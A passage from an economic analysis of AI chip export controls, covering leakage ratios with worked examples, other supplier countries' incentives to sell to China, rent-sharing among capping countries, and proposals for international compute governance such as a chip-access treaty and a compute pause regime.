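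Limits on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's chips, while limits on chipmaking machines and memory reduce how many Huawei can supply. Both sides also tend to treat these controls as one thing. McGuire says China cannot make enough of Huawei's 910C chips to meet demand, so extra customers now do little to raise Huawei's output, though they can still help improve its software. Once Chinese companies can make enough memory, perhaps around 2028, losing access to Nvidia's chips would do more to raise Chinese production, so the critics' argument is likely to get stronger.

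### Calculating leakage

Economists measure this kind of leakage as a ratio:

leakage = rise in supply outside the limit / cut in supply inside it

If a country exports 100 fewer chips and factories elsewhere make 20 more as a result, leakage is 20%. The chips should be weighted by performance, or a weak chip will count as a full replacement for a strong one.

The earlier invented example can include Chinese chipmakers if smuggling is left out. Buyers in China pay P = 100 − Q, American chips cost 30, and the last of C Chinese chips costs 20 + 4C to make. With no limits the price is 30, so Chinese companies make 2.5 chips and American ones sell the other 67.5. Under an American quota of 20:

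100 − (20 + C) = 20 + 4C, so C = 12

American companies sell 47.5 fewer chips and Chinese companies make 9.5 more, so leakage is 9.5 / 47.5, or 20%. The result depends on how easily Chinese factories can expand:

| Chinese chipmakers | Output with no limits | Output under the quota | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can make at most 5, because memory is short | 2.5 | 5 | 5% |
| Last chip costs 20 + 4C | 2.5 | 12 | 20% |
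| Last chip costs 20 + C, after building new factories | 10 | 30 | 50% |

The first row is closest to China's position today, and the other rows describe positions it could move toward, so a quota that works well in its first year may leak much more by its fifth.

Sales figures are a poor guide to the leakage ratio. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by about 264,000. That would mean leakage of 50% if export controls had caused both changes, but Huawei would have grown anyway, and Beijing caused part of Nvidia's fall. Chip counts also ignore differences in processing power. If the missing Nvidia chips were mostly H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, Huawei's extra chips may have more than replaced the computing power that China lost. Limits on weak chips are easier to get around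 because Chinese factories can already make chips that are as good.

### Why are other supplier countries tempted to sell?

The United States does not control the supply chain alone. Whether another country gains when American companies hold back depends on what it sells.

Japan gains the most directly from American limits on chipmaking equipment, because Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. If the American companies stop selling to Chinese factories, Tokyo Electron can sell more and charge more.

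The Netherlands has no competitor in extreme-ultraviolet machines, but a Dutch limit on older lithography machines would send Chinese customers to Nikon and Canon in Japan. Each country would therefore prefer the other to impose a limit first.

**South Korea** could sell Huawei the memory it lacks. At $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls very conservative, the 96 gigabytes in a basic 950DT would cost $1,440. Huawei could pay several times that and still make money on a $20,000 chip. The stockpile shows how much Chinese companies were willing to buy while they could.

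Taiwan could sell China chips that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, cannot make. If TSMC refused an order and South Korea's Samsung accepted it, Taiwan would lose the business and China would still get the chips.

Each country keeps all the profit from its own chip sales but bears only part of the harm. So far the United States has dealt with this incentive to sell mainly through diplomacy and the foreign direct product rule, which lets it restrict foreign goods that depend on American technology. This approach costs the Treasury little, but it gives foreign companies a reason to design products without American parts.

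A group of supplier countries could instead share the scarcity rent. Suppose four countries agree to cap exports to China and divide the certificates equally. A country that leaves loses its share but can sell 10 chips outside the cap, while the other three still export the full capped amount. The other numbers come from the leakage example, except that Chinese factories make no chips. With a cap of 20, the certificates earn $1 billion a year, or $250 million for each country. A country that left would push the price down from 80 to 70 and earn $400 million.

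| Total cap | Each country's share of the rent | What a country earns by leaving | Extra payment needed to keep it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a ban) | $0 | $600 million | $600 million |
| 20 | $250 million | $400 million | $150 million |
| 30 | $300 million | $300 million | $0 |
| 40 | $300 million | $200 million | $0 |

A ban is the hardest agreement to sustain because it produces no rent to share and gives countries the most to gain by leaving. A looser cap can pay for itself, but it lets China have more chips. Countries that care about the harm will stay in for less money than the amounts in the table.

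No country could realistically leave the agreement and sell complete AI chips by itself, because each makes only some of the parts. The agreement is therefore more stable for finished chips than for memory and chipmaking machines, which China can combine with its own technology. Each country's share should reflect this. South Korea might reasonably ask for more than a quarter while memory is the bottleneck, but its claim would weaken once Chinese companies could make their own memory.

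### International agreements and countries that stay out

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to chips as an incentive for countries to regulate AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI models. Members would start with a registry of chips, then add random audits, and later add features built into the chips. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each product on the main list of dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59.

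A country that stayed out of the agreement would lose its chip imports. This is a strong threat to Brazil or India, which have no alternative to Nvidia on a similar scale, but a weak one to China, which already faces limits on the chips it can buy and makes its own. China might gain more by joining, since certification would reopen trade. The United States would then have to accept sales to a military rival in return for inspections. The agreement controls who can import chips, not how many, so it would not by itself stop a certified country from buying millions.

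*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to halt all training runs above a compute threshold, which experts would revise as algorithms improved. This "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits built into chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and legal limits, including production quotas. Countries outside the regime could face export controls on both chips and the machines that make them. The controls on machines matter more in the long run, because without them an outside country could make the chips it could no longer buy.

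Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two, the Pause Button and an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues. Only Scher's would also stop outsiders from renting members' chips over the cloud, a gap that Chinese companies have used for years. Koopmanschap and Barten would add a presumption against transferring chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would halt production at any factory that nobody can track.

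The analysis leaves politics aside. A member country can close its own factories, but if China has not joined, someone would have to persuade or force it to close SMIC. Plan A's tradeable permits avoid this problem by assuming that China signs.

If a cap excluded China, Chinese production would offset some of the cut in chip supply, though probably not much at first. If the members had halved Nvidia's 2026 output, a cut of 11.5 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei had somehow doubled its own by adding 880,000, Huawei's extra chips would have offset less than 8% of the cut. A cap meant to slow AI worldwide would still have been mostly effective. But Huawei's output would have risen from 4% of Nvidia's to 15%. A government mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would be unlikely to accept that, even though so little of the cut had been offset.
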